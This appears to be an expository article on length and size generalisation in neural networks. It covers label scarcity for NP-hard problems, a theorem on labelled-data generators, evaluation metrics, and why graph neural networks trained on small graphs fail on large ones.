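# Length generalisation: how models trained on small instances perform on larger ones

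## Training on small instances and testing on large ones

Length generalisation is the ability of a trained model to keep its performance on inputs larger than any in its training data. In a typical example from *The Imitation Game* (2025), a model that learns addition from sums of 10 to 30 digits should still add correctly at 30 to 50 digits. Researchers usually say "length" when the inputs are sequences, such as digits or words, and "size" when they are unordered sets or graphs (nodes joined by edges). The ability is useful because people often need to solve large inputs, which are harder to train on. They take more memory and computing time, they are rarer, and for many problems nobody can supply the correct answers.

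### The setting in symbols

The training set contains pairs (x, f(x)), where f gives the correct answer for each input x and the input's size |x| is at most N. The model is then tested on instances of size n > N with its parameters unchanged, which is what "zero-shot" means here. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies an idealised version in which the training set contains every input up to length N and the learner succeeds only if the function it returns matches f at every length. In experiments, the training set is a sample, the model is tested at a few larger sizes, and some error is acceptable.

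The training data do not determine how a model behaves beyond size N, because a function that agrees with f up to N and returns zero for everything larger also fits them perfectly. In a neural network, the architecture and training procedure determine which of the functions that fit is learned. Chen and his co-authors analyse a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with the data. The N this learner needs depends on how complicated f is. If f is computed by a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between c states, N = 2c − 2 is enough. This result assumes unlimited computation, and there is no such guarantee for networks trained in the usual way, by small repeated adjustments of their parameters.

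Other definitions do not require the model to match f exactly. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a learning algorithm generalises in length if, for any error tolerance, there is some training size n₀ beyond which the learned model stays within that tolerance on arbitrarily large problems. This is still a strong requirement, since one might expect the error to grow with problem size. For language models, *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word (lower is better). At every position beyond the training length, up to the length of interest, the model's perplexity must be no higher than the lowest it reaches at any position within the training length.

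Ordinary learning theory is of limited use here because it assumes that training and test instances come from the same distribution, whereas a test instance of size n has probability zero in training. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats size generalisation as closely related to, but distinct from, the wider problem of distribution shift.

### How one network takes inputs of any size

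A graph neural network built for ten-node graphs can run on ten thousand nodes because it applies the same small function many times. The network keeps a list of numbers, called the state, for each node. In each round, it adds or averages the states of each node's neighbours and uses the function to combine the result with the node's own state. The function's parameters are the same at every node, so a larger graph requires more applications of the function but no new parameters. For tasks that need one answer about the whole graph, the network adds or averages the final states.

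A transformer processes a sequence similarly. It compares each item with the others, uses a function called softmax to turn the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of what the others contain. It can accept a sequence of any length because it uses the same parameters for every item and can average over any number of items. Recurrent models also accept any length, since they read a sequence item by item and carry a state of fixed size.

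*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how one fixed set of parameters defines a series of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one for each input size. Training on small instances fits the first N functions. The same parameters also determine the later functions, but no training example tests them.

A network can accept a large input and still answer it incorrectly. Suppose two networks are trained to sum a list, and one adds its final states while the other averages them. If every training list has ten entries, the two differ only by a factor of ten, which training can correct for, so both can be perfect on lists of that length and the training data can't distinguish them. On lists of a hundred entries, the averaging network returns a tenth of the right answer. If the target were the average instead, the adding network would fail, returning ten times the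 right answer.

A similar coincidence can occur with attention. Suppose that each item's output contains a stray contribution a from the item itself and −a/(L₀ − 1) from each of the others, where L₀ is the training length. At length L₀ these contributions cancel, so the training error is zero. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) derives the error at any other length L, which is a(L₀ − L)/(L₀ − 1). With L₀ = 10 and L = 100, the error is −10a. It is zero at every length only if a is zero.

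### Hard problems and four ways to attack them

Many tasks used to test size generalisation are optimisation problems on graphs. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. This problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning within a time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

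No known algorithm solves NP-hard routing problems to optimality in polynomial time. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that this is impossible, as most researchers believe, but it is unproven because P versus NP is still open. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem. The best exact methods for that problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which is about a million at 20 cities and about 10³⁰ at 100.

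Four approaches recur, and they differ in what they learn from.

- **Supervised learning** pairs each training instance with a correct answer, often one that an expert solver has computed, and the model learns to reproduce it. Ba and her or his co-authors note that such a model is unlikely to surpass the solver it imitates.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model build a solution through a series of choices, such as which city to visit next, and then gives it a score, such as the negative of the tour's length. It needs no solved instances and could in principle beat every known strategy, though one score at the end of many choices is a thin signal to learn from.
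- **Unsupervised learning**, in the form that *UniHetCO* (2026) describes, has the network assign each node a number between 0 and 1, a soft version of "take it or leave it", and trains it to lower a smooth objective that equals the true cost whenever all the numbers are exactly 0 or 1. The soft answer must still become a definite one, and *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) names the gap between the two as a source of worse solutions.
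- **Training-free solvers** have no training set and optimise the objective afresh for the single instance at hand. Velasquez, Jha and Alkhouri (2025), in *On the Dataless Training of Neural Networks*, survey the neural variety, in which a network's weights serve as the variables of that one optimisation.

Training-free solvers and zero-shot models are easily confused because neither trains on further examples before solving a new instance. But a zero-shot model depends on its earlier training, and hence on the training size N, whereas a training-free solver has no N to exceed. Large instances can still be harder for a training-free solver, because the search takes longer and has more places to get stuck. It also has to run the full optimisation for every instance.

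### Measuring performance when the answers grow

The simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the prediction and the correct answer. It is a poor guide across sizes because it can grow simply because the correct answers are larger. *Some Thoughts on Graph Similarity* (2024) works out an example using graph edit distance, the smallest number of node and edge changes that turns one graph into another. It compares two graphs with 2n nodes each. In the first, every pair of nodes is joined. In the second, the nodes are split into two halves of n, and each node is joined only to every node in the other half. The distance between the graphs is n(n − 1), because all the edges inside each half must be deleted from the first graph to produce the second. This is 20 for graphs of 10 nodes and 2,450 for graphs of 100 nodes. A model that always guesses 10% too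 low has an absolute error of 2 on the smaller graphs and 245 on the larger ones, although its relative error is the same.

The right quantity to divide by depends on the kind of graph. In this example, the distance is 44% of the number of possible edges at 10 nodes and 49% at 100, so the two sizes are comparable. The same division would be useless for sparse graphs, whose edges grow only in proportion to the number of nodes, because as they grew they would all look nearly identical to a graph with no edges.

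*Scaling Graph Similarity Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses relative absolute error, which compares the model's error with that of always guessing the mean answer from the training data, so the scale of the answers cancels out. This baseline can be too easy to beat under a size shift. If the mean comes from small graphs and the test graphs are large, the constant guess is far too low, and almost any model scores well by comparison.

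Exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are right after rounding, has the opposite bias. An error of one unit counts as a failure whether the true distance is 5 or 500, so the test becomes stricter as the answers grow. Ranking metrics avoid the problem of units because they measure only whether the model puts the most similar graphs first. But a score such as the number of the true top ten that the model finds is hard to compare across graph sizes if the pool of candidates also grows.

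For optimisation problems, the usual measure is the optimality gap. *ConstraintBench* (2026) defines it as (f(x) − f(x₀)) / |f(x₀)|, where f is the quantity to be minimised, x is the model's solution and x₀ is the best possible one. If the shortest tour is 100 km, a 105 km tour has a gap of 5%. The optimum is often unknown for large instances, so researchers use the best known solution instead. *VeloxQ* (2025) calls the result a "reference gap" to distinguish it from the true optimality gap. A weak reference makes the model look closer to the optimum than it is.

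An average gap also leaves out instances that produced no usable answer. Ba and colleagues therefore separately count how many instances a solver completes without running out of memory, exceeding ten hours or returning a solution with a gap above 100%. Without that count, a solver that fails on the hardest instances could look better than it is, because those instances are missing from its average.

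### Compounding errors and lost skill

Even with a suitable measure, a fall in accuracy on larger instances can mean either that the model gets worse at each step or just that there are more steps to get right. Suppose a task has k steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is then pᵏ. At p = 0.99, the model gets all the steps right 90.4% of the time on a 10-step task and 36.6% of the time on a 100-step task, although its accuracy per step is the same.

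| Steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

The formula can be rearranged to show how long a task can be before success falls below some level s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this length as ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, where p is the accuracy per step. For s = 0.5, it is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error per step to a tenth therefore multiplies the manageable length by about ten, but this gain would barely show up in a test on short instances.

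The estimate pᵏ assumes that accuracy per step, p, stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Real models break all three assumptions, so their accuracy can be higher or lower than pᵏ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pᵏ as only a baseline, since a model that corrects its mistakes will do better. A model whose errors cluster in a few runs will also do better. If 99 runs in 100 are flawless and every step of the other is wrong, accuracy is 99% both per step and on whole answers, at any length.

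If a model loses skill on larger instances, its accuracy falls below the baseline. Suppose the model above completes only 10% of its 100-step instances, when compounding alone would give 36.6%. If the errors are still independent, accuracy per step must have dropped from 99% to about 97.7%, so the error rate has more than doubled. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose reporting the logarithm of expected over observed success, here ln(0.366/0.10) ≈ 1.3, where zero would mean that compounding explains the whole fall. They note that this number does not identify the cause. The individual steps may be harder in a large instance, or the accumulated earlier work may disturb the later steps, and separate experiments are needed to tell which. One useful test is to score each step on its own, as Sinha and colleagues do, by checking whether the model updates the previous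 state correctly even if that state was already wrong. If the score is flat along the sequence, the model has kept its skill.

Unlike all-or-nothing accuracy, a relative measure such as percentage of excess distance does not get worse just because a larger instance has more places to make errors. If a routing model adds 2% of unnecessary distance in every part of a tour, the whole tour is 2% too long at any size. Growth in that percentage on larger instances is therefore harder to attribute to compounding errors, provided the reference solutions are equally good at each size.

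The arithmetic leaves several questions open. Why do people so often have to train on small instances? What changes inside a network when the input is larger than anything in its training data, and does the network lose skill or only have more chances to make errors? Does a model trained on the objective generalise better to larger instances than one trained on solved examples, and is either worth training when a solver that needs no training is available? How far beyond N can a network generalise if the steps of a known algorithm are built into it?

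## Why correct answers are scarce for large instances

People often train on small instances because those are the only ones they can label. For an NP-hard problem, the time needed to compute a correct answer usually grows much faster than the instance. The travelling salesman problem takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so each additional city doubles the time. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about a millisecond for 20 cities, 13 days for 50 and 36 years for 60. In general, as Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2022) explain in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, the number of candidate solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables, so exact solutions stop being feasible beyond some size.

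These are worst-case figures, and practical solvers often do far better. In 2006 the program Concorde found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points, although it needed about 136 years of processor time. A training set also requires solving many instances. A million instances take 12 days of computing at one second each and 114 years at one hour each. Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. People want a network because exact solvers are too slow on hard instances, but training it requires many hard instances that a solver has already solved.

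### Three substitutes for exact labels

Researchers usually work around this scarcity in one of three ways. They compute exact answers only for small instances, build large instances around an answer chosen in advance, or accept near-optimal answers from a heuristic, a fast method with no guarantee of finding the optimum. Each approach biases both the training and the test.

Exact labels on small instances are correct, but training on them creates a size shift, and researchers cannot measure the model's error at the larger sizes that matter. They can test on instances slightly larger than those used in training, because a test set needs fewer instances. For example, the computing needed to find exact tours for a million 30-city training instances could instead find them for a thousand test instances of about 40 cities. This assumes that computing grows as 2ⁿ, so that adding ten cities multiplies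 the computing per instance by about a thousand.

A time limit on the solver adds another bias. Instances that take too long to solve go unlabelled, so the labelled set contains mostly easier ones, and the share left out grows with instance size. If the solver finishes 99% of the 20-node instances but only 40% of the 60-node ones, the model's score at 60 nodes covers roughly the easiest 40%. A model that gets worse at larger sizes could therefore appear to perform as well on them as on small ones.

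Building an instance around a known answer removes the need to run a solver. For example, the maximum clique problem is to find the largest set of nodes in a graph in which every two share an edge. In a fraction of a second, a computer can join each pair of 1,000 nodes with probability ½, then pick 100 of the nodes and join them all to one another. The largest clique that arises by chance in such a graph has about 15 nodes, so the planted clique is almost certainly the right answer.

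But the planted clique's members have about 549 neighbours on average and the other nodes about 500, a difference of roughly three standard deviations. Choosing the 100 nodes with the most neighbours would recover about 85 of the clique's members. A network can learn this shortcut without learning anything about cliques, and it will also do well on test graphs built in the same way.

The shortcut works better on larger graphs. If the planted clique always contains a tenth of the nodes, its members have more neighbours than other nodes by about one standard deviation in graphs of 100 nodes and ten in graphs of 10,000. A model that ranks nodes by their number of neighbours would become more accurate as the graphs grew, which would look like excellent length generalisation even though the larger instances are just easier. A smaller planted clique is harder to spot, but as its size approaches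 that of the cliques that arise by chance, it becomes less certain that the planted clique is the largest.

When the goal is to minimise something, such as the length of a tour or the number of edits between two graphs, a heuristic label is either correct or too high, because no valid solution has a value below the optimum. Researchers have used heuristics to label the larger pairs in some graph edit distance benchmarks.

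Suppose the reference answers come from a heuristic whose distances are exact on graphs of 10 nodes and 10% too high on graphs of 100. If a model returned the true distance for every pair, its answers would appear perfect at 10 nodes and 9% too low at 100, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it fails to generalise. A model that reproduced the heuristic's errors would score better. If the larger graphs were also in the training set, training would push the model towards those errors.

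Labels produced by a heuristic may not be optimal, but this matters less when the model returns a complete solution. We can measure a tour, and if it is shorter than the reference tour, the reference was not optimal. When the model returns only a number, there is no solution to check, so a prediction below the label could be an improvement on the heuristic or a mistake.

### A limit on fast generators of labelled data

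Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that, under the common assumption that NP differs from coNP, any polynomial-time generator of labelled instances of an NP-hard problem samples from an easier subproblem. Under this assumption, even a cleverer generator cannot efficiently produce large instances that have guaranteed labels and are as hard as the full problem.

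A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, meaning a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is in coNP if every "no" answer has one. For example, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a clique of k nodes is in NP, because the k nodes of the clique certify a "yes". Nobody knows a certificate for "no" that is short for every graph, and most researchers believe that none exists. Because the clique problem is among the hardest in NP (NP-complete), this belief is equivalent to the assumption that NP and coNP differ.

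The proof uses the generator's random bits as certificates. A generator is a program that takes a string of random bits r and outputs an instance x with its correct label y. Since it runs in polynomial time, it can read only polynomially many bits. Anyone who has r can run the generator again and confirm that it outputs x with the label y. The generator never mislabels an instance, so this check proves the answer, whether it is "yes" or "no".

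Both answers therefore have short certificates on the instances that the generator can produce, so this subproblem lies in both NP and coNP. If the generator could produce every instance, the whole problem would lie in coNP. Since the problem is NP-hard, every other problem in NP would also lie in coNP, and the two classes would be equal. That contradicts the assumption that they differ, so the generator must miss some instances. The instances it does produce cannot form an NP-hard problem either, because a polynomial-time translation would then turn any problem in NP into instances with certificates for both answers, and the classes would again be equal.

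A simple generator for the clique question misses some graphs. To make a "yes" instance, it plants a clique of k nodes. To make a "no" instance, it gives each node one of k − 1 colours and joins only nodes of different colours. A clique of k nodes would need k colours, so the graph cannot contain one, and the colouring is the certificate. When k = 3, a ring of five nodes is a "no" instance because no three of its nodes are all joined to each other. But two colours are not enough to colour the ring without giving two neighbours the same one, so the generator can never output it. A programmer could add rules for rings and other graphs, but if NP differs from coNP, no polynomial-time generator will cover every graph.

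An easier problem can still be hard. For example, factoring whole numbers, put as a yes-or-no question, lies in both NP and coNP, and the RSA encryption system relies on its being hard. The argument also doesn't establish how many instances a generator misses, so we can't use it to predict how much accuracy a model trained on the generator's output would lose on those instances.

The theorem applies directly to generators that choose the answer in advance, provided their labels are always correct. It also applies to an exact solver with a polynomial time limit, where the data is biased because it contains only instances that the solver can already handle quickly. The theorem does not apply to exact labelling without a time limit, because that takes longer than polynomial time, or to heuristic labelling, because that is sometimes wrong.

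### The database-query experiment

Yehuda and colleagues examined the practical effect on conjunctive query containment, an NP-hard problem about databases. A conjunctive query asks for records that meet several conditions at once. One query is contained in another if, on every possible database, all its results are also results of the other. For example, "customers who bought a book and a lamp" is contained in "customers who bought a book". Adding conditions to a query easily produces a contained pair, but containment can be very hard to detect when the queries are longer.

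They found that common ways of generating data for this problem produce biased datasets, which lead practitioners to overestimate how accurate their models are.

The theorem's mechanism may not be the only cause of such an overestimate. Models commonly lose accuracy on instances from a different distribution than the training data, even when those instances are no harder. Either way, a test set from the training generator misses the same kinds of instances as the training set, so a careful evaluation needs some instances from another source, even if they are so hard to label that there can only be a few.

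### Training without labels and aiming at the average

The theorem is about labelled data, so it does not rule out training on the objective alone. Scoring a proposed solution is often easy even when finding the best one is infeasible. Karalias and Loukas illustrate this with the maximum cut problem, where the goal is to split a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. If a coin flip decides each node's group, each edge has a probability of ½ of running between the groups, so the expected number of such edges is half the total. At least one split must therefore have at least half the edges running between the groups.

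An algorithm can find a split of this kind by going through the nodes one at a time and putting each in the group that gives the higher expected number of cut edges, given the choices already made. This expected number never falls, so the final split cuts at least half the edges. No split can cut more than all the edges, so the result cuts at least half as many as the optimum. This guarantee holds for graphs of any size, even when the optimum is unknown.

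In Karalias and Loukas's method, a graph neural network replaces the coins with a learned probability for each node. Training lowers the expected objective value of the resulting set of nodes plus a penalty for the probability that the set breaks a constraint. If this total is low enough on a given graph, a valid solution with a low objective value must exist, and the node-by-node procedure can extract one. For the clique problem, computing the total takes time proportional to the number of edges, so training on a graph with ten times as many edges takes about ten times as long per step. Finding the largest clique to use as a label could take far longer.

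Schuetz and colleagues also do without a training set, and they report that their solver scales to problems with millions of variables. Evaluating the solver still requires correct answers, but at that size there is usually no exact answer available, so researchers have to compare its result with a mathematical bound or with what other solvers find.

A model can also perform well on average over a chosen distribution without solving every instance. A delivery company needs short routes in its own city, so it doesn't matter if its model fails on maps its drivers will never use. Karalias and Loukas describe this as the general hope behind neural approaches, which try to avoid the worst case by concentrating on the instances that occur in the data. A generator that never produces certain kinds of instances therefore does little harm unless they occur in the company's own data, in which case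 the company may discover the gap only when the model fails.

Strict length generalisation is almost certainly impossible for NP-hard problems, because it requires the learned function to match the true one at every length. The trained networks used in this field run in polynomial time. If one of them, with fixed parameters, solved an NP-hard problem correctly at every size, it would be a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem, and P would equal NP. If P and NP differ, no training set could produce such a network, however large and well labelled it was.

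### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the cost of labels

Until October 2026, researchers had a more precise argument, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that exact labels must require a lot of computation. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false. Under this hypothesis, every 3-SAT algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c > 0 is a constant that is the same for all algorithms. Lower bounds for many other problems depended on it. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, if the hypothesis were true, the clique problem would also need time exponential in the number of nodes.

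OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis that month with separate algorithms. OpenAI's takes 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, times a polynomial in the formula's size. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, as the refutation requires. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the other algorithm. An internal Claude model found its core on October 16 without human input. Both algorithms can also count the satisfying assignments, and both companies produced computer-checked proofs. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a simpler, elementary proof of 18 pages, as *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports.

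The hypothesis no longer gives a reason to think that exact labelling must take exponential time. Fortnow points out that the bounds derived from it have lost their support but may still be true.

In practice, though, labels take as much computation as before. The exponent in OpenAI's bound grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the unstated constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and drops to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. The real threshold is much higher. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version with this running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

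The travelling salesman problem keeps its 2ⁿ running time because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. One natural translation uses a variable for each pair of city and tour position, so 100 cities require at least 10,000 variables. A search slightly faster than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps does not help when a direct method takes about 2¹⁰⁰. According to Fortnow, subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and OpenAI's result does not come close to that.

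The refutation does not affect the theorem about generators either. That theorem assumes only that NP and coNP differ, and a 3-SAT algorithm that is subexponential but still slower than polynomial does not contradict this. P versus NP also remains open. A proof that NP and coNP differ would settle it, because if P equalled NP, then NP and coNP would be equal as well.

### Tasks with cheap answers at every size

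Addition and sorting have none of these difficulties. A computer can add two thousand-digit numbers almost instantly, and it can sort a million items with about 20 million comparisons. A generator for such a task can pick any instance and then compute the answer, so it doesn't have to be limited to an easier subproblem. Some scientific labels fall between these extremes. In quantum chemistry, for example, the running time of a standard high-accuracy calculation grows with about the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by about 128.

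When correct answers are easy to compute for large inputs, training only on small ones is a choice. One reason to do so is that training on longer inputs takes more computation. A standard transformer makes a hundred times as many comparisons between items when the input is ten times as long. The other reason is to test whether a model has learned a procedure or only patterns that work at the training length. For example, an experimenter might train a model on sums of up to 30 digits and hold back 50-digit sums for testing. Because the answers are exact at every length, faulty labels cannot explain a drop in accuracy on the longer sums.

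Even when correct answers are easy to compute, a sample does not necessarily cover the cases that matter. When two numbers are added, a carry passes through a column only if the two digits there sum to 9, which happens in about one column in ten if the digits are random. A carry that enters a stretch of ten columns therefore passes through all of them about once in ten billion times. A model trained and tested on random sums could handle long carries badly without anyone noticing. A researcher who suspects this problem can easily generate as many sums with long carries as needed, at any length, and label them correctly.

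## Why a model that fits small graphs can fail on large ones

Small graphs lack many of the situations that occur in large ones, just as random sums almost never contain a long carry. A graph neural network computes each node's state from the nodes around it, and in many kinds of graph those surroundings change with the size of the graph. For example, the best-connected member of a large social network may have more friends than a small network has members, so a training set of small networks does not determine the model's output for that person.

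### Neighbourhoods that small graphs do not contain

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "d-pattern" for what a network can detect about a node in d rounds of message passing. If the nodes have no features, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, or number of neighbours. Its 2-pattern is its degree and the degrees of its neighbours, in no particular order. In general, a node's d-pattern consists of its (d − 1)-pattern and the number of neighbours that have each (d − 1)-pattern.

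A network with d rounds gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern, even if the graphs around them differ. For example, a node in a triangle and a node in a ring of six both have two neighbours, which have two neighbours each, and so on, so the network can't distinguish them however many rounds it has.

Conversely, Yehudai and colleagues prove that for any finite list of d-patterns and any choice of an output for each, some network with d + 2 layers returns exactly those outputs. A wide enough network can therefore act as a lookup table, with each pattern's output set independently of the others.

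A network can make no errors on small graphs and arbitrarily large errors on all large ones if every large graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. For any task that a network of depth d can solve, a network with at most d + 3 layers can assign correct values to the patterns in the small graphs and absurd values to all others. For example, a network can count edges correctly by outputting each node's degree, adding these up and halving the total. A bad solution does the same for degrees up to 19 but outputs a million for any higher degree.

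Random graphs show how completely the patterns can change. In the table, p is the probability that an edge joins any two nodes.

| Graph | Average degree | Average degree ÷ number of nodes | Expected triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes, p = 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.475 | 143 |
| 100 nodes, p = 0.5 | 49.5 | 0.495 | 20,213 |
| 100 nodes, p = 0.096 | 9.5 | 0.095 | 143 |

No node in a 20-node graph can have more than 19 neighbours. At 100 nodes and the same edge probability p, nearly every node has between 35 and 65, and the chance that a given node has 19 or fewer is about two in ten billion. Almost every node in the larger graph therefore has a local pattern that was absent from the training data. If p falls enough to keep the average degree at 9.5, only about one node in a thousand has more than 19 neighbours.

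### Whether training finds the bad solutions

The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but training might avoid them. Yehudai and colleagues tested this by training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network with fixed random parameters. The teacher could label graphs of any size, and the student was large enough to copy it exactly, so a solution that works at every size was available.

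The students trained on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes with p = 0.3, and they had almost no error on new graphs like these. As the test graphs grew to 150 nodes, the error rose steeply when p stayed the same, but much less when p was lowered to keep the average degree constant. In another test, with graphs of 100 nodes and varying p, the students did best at p = 0.15, where the average degree is close to that of the training graphs, rather than at the training value of 0.3. The change in degree evidently raised the error more than the change in size.

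A model can fail to generalise even when its task is only to count edges. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer network trained on data with too little variety reaches a solution that does not generalise, with probability 1 over its random starting parameters. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the network outputs a times the number of nodes plus w times the sum of the degrees, and every node in the training graphs has four neighbours. A graph of n nodes then has 2n edges and its degrees sum to 4n, so any a and w with a + 4w = 2 fit perfectly. The correct solution is a = 0 and w = ½, but a = 2 and w = 0 fits just as well, although it only doubles the number of nodes.

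Gradient descent, the usual training method, goes from its random starting point to the nearest solution that fits, and the chance that this is the correct one is zero. A penalty on large parameters doesn't help, because it favours the incorrect solution a = 2/17 and w = 8/17. On graphs where every node has ten neighbours, that solution finds 3.5% too few edges, a far smaller error than the theorem allows. A few training graphs with six neighbours per node would remove the ambiguity, because only the correct solution fits both kinds of graph.

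More recent experiments also suggest that node degrees matter. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained models on 64-node graphs to learn how each node's state changes over time, for instance as a disease spreads, and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes. Errors grew with graph size when degrees were very uneven, with a few hubs having many neighbours, but much less when they were more even. The exceptions were systems such as the epidemic model, in which a node's state does not get larger as the graph grows. Growing degrees do not always cause failure. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026), a suitable training set and penalty kept the error on a shortest-path task from rising as graphs grew from 64 to 1,024 nodes.

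### Learning the patterns of large graphs without labels

Large graphs are often easy to obtain even when their labels are not, so Yehudai and colleagues pretrained a network on small and large graphs using a task that needs no labels. For each node, they built a tree of its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, and trained the network to predict how many nodes of each type the tree contained at each level. The network then learned the target task from labelled small graphs.

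They tested this on seven datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, training on the smallest half of the graphs and testing on the largest tenth. With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 70.0% on small graphs and 63.5% on large ones. Pretraining raised the average on large graphs to 67.5%, recovering a little over half of the loss. The gain was uneven across datasets, and results varied a lot between runs. On one social dataset, Deezer, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 44.0%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Learning both tasks at the same time, instead of one after the other, gave an average of only 63.6% on large graphs.

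The datasets also suggest that local patterns don't fully explain the failure. Yehudai and colleagues measured how much the d-patterns of small and large graphs differ on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two molecular datasets, NCI1 and NCI109, scored only 0.16, but accuracy fell by nearly ten percentage points on their large graphs. The Twitch social network dataset scored 1, and accuracy fell by about nine points.

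Another remedy is to generate larger training graphs artificially. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) added 1% more graphs to the training set. The new graphs were twice as large on average and were drawn from a random-graph model fitted to each class. This consistently reduced the error when the size gap was wide, but the gains on three real datasets were modest. The method also assumes that large graphs follow the model fitted to small ones, which is often uncertain.

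### Guarantees from continuity

Real networks do well on many unseen patterns, unlike a lookup table, which only separates seen patterns from unseen ones. A node with ten neighbours, each with one of eight possible degrees, has 19,448 possible 2-patterns, so even a new graph of the training size is likely to contain some that the training set lacks. Networks usually perform well on these new patterns because they resemble old ones. A guarantee for larger graphs needs a similar notion of resemblance between inputs of different sizes.

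Levin and colleagues first choose which inputs of different sizes count as equivalent. One choice is duplication, which makes the set {2, 4} equivalent to {2, 2, 4, 4}. Another is zero-padding, which makes it equivalent to {2, 4, 0, 0}. For graphs, they use duplication, replacing every node with the same number of copies, which inherit its edges. They then choose a distance that is defined between inputs of any size and is zero between equivalent ones.

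A model is compatible with this choice if equivalent inputs always give the same output. It is transferable if it is also continuous, meaning that inputs a small distance apart give similar outputs. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) explains that continuity is the more useful property because a large test input is rarely exactly equivalent to a training input but may well be close to one.

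The basic bound is short. Let x be an input of size n and y an input of size m, and let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance. Then

|fₙ(x) − fₘ(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

The sizes n and m do not appear on the right-hand side. If x and y both approximate the same infinitely large object, with errors R(n) and R(m), the model's outputs on them differ by at most a constant times R(n) + R(m). A model that is right on the training graphs but very wrong on graphs close to them must therefore have a very large L.

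Levin and colleagues derive a bound on learning from this. Suppose that a model trains on k examples of size n. With high probability, the gap between its average training error and its expected error in the limit of infinite size is at most

C · (Wₙ + εₖ) + δₖ,

where Wₙ is the distance between the distribution of training examples and that of the limiting objects, C grows with the model's Lipschitz constant, and εₖ and δₖ shrink as k grows. Larger training instances, more of them and a smoother model all tighten the bound. It assumes that the correct answers also settle down as the inputs grow.

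Whether a network satisfies the conditions depends on how it combines its inputs. For sets, the results are as follows.

| Combination | Zero-padding | Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Transferable if a zero contributes nothing | Not compatible |
| Mean | Not compatible | Transferable |
| Maximum | Not compatible | Compatible, but transferable only if the distance is the largest difference between matched elements |

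The set {2, 4} shows the difference between the first two. Zero-padding it to {2, 4, 0, 0} keeps the sum at 6 but halves the mean from 3 to 1.5. Duplicating its elements to get {2, 2, 4, 4} doubles the sum to 12 and keeps the mean at 3.

In message passing on graphs, a normalised sum adds up the neighbours' states and divides by the number of nodes in the whole graph. Levin and colleagues prove that this sum is transferable under duplication, provided the functions applied before and after it are smooth enough. It reverses the earlier conclusion about which way of growing random graphs is harmful. With a plain sum, what each node receives changes if p is constant but not if the average degree is constant. With the normalised sum, it stays nearly the same if p is constant (0.475 against 0.495 in the table) but changes greatly if the average degree is constant (0.475 against 0.095). As with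 adding and averaging a list, training graphs of a single size are not enough to tell which network is right, because that depends on how the graphs grow.

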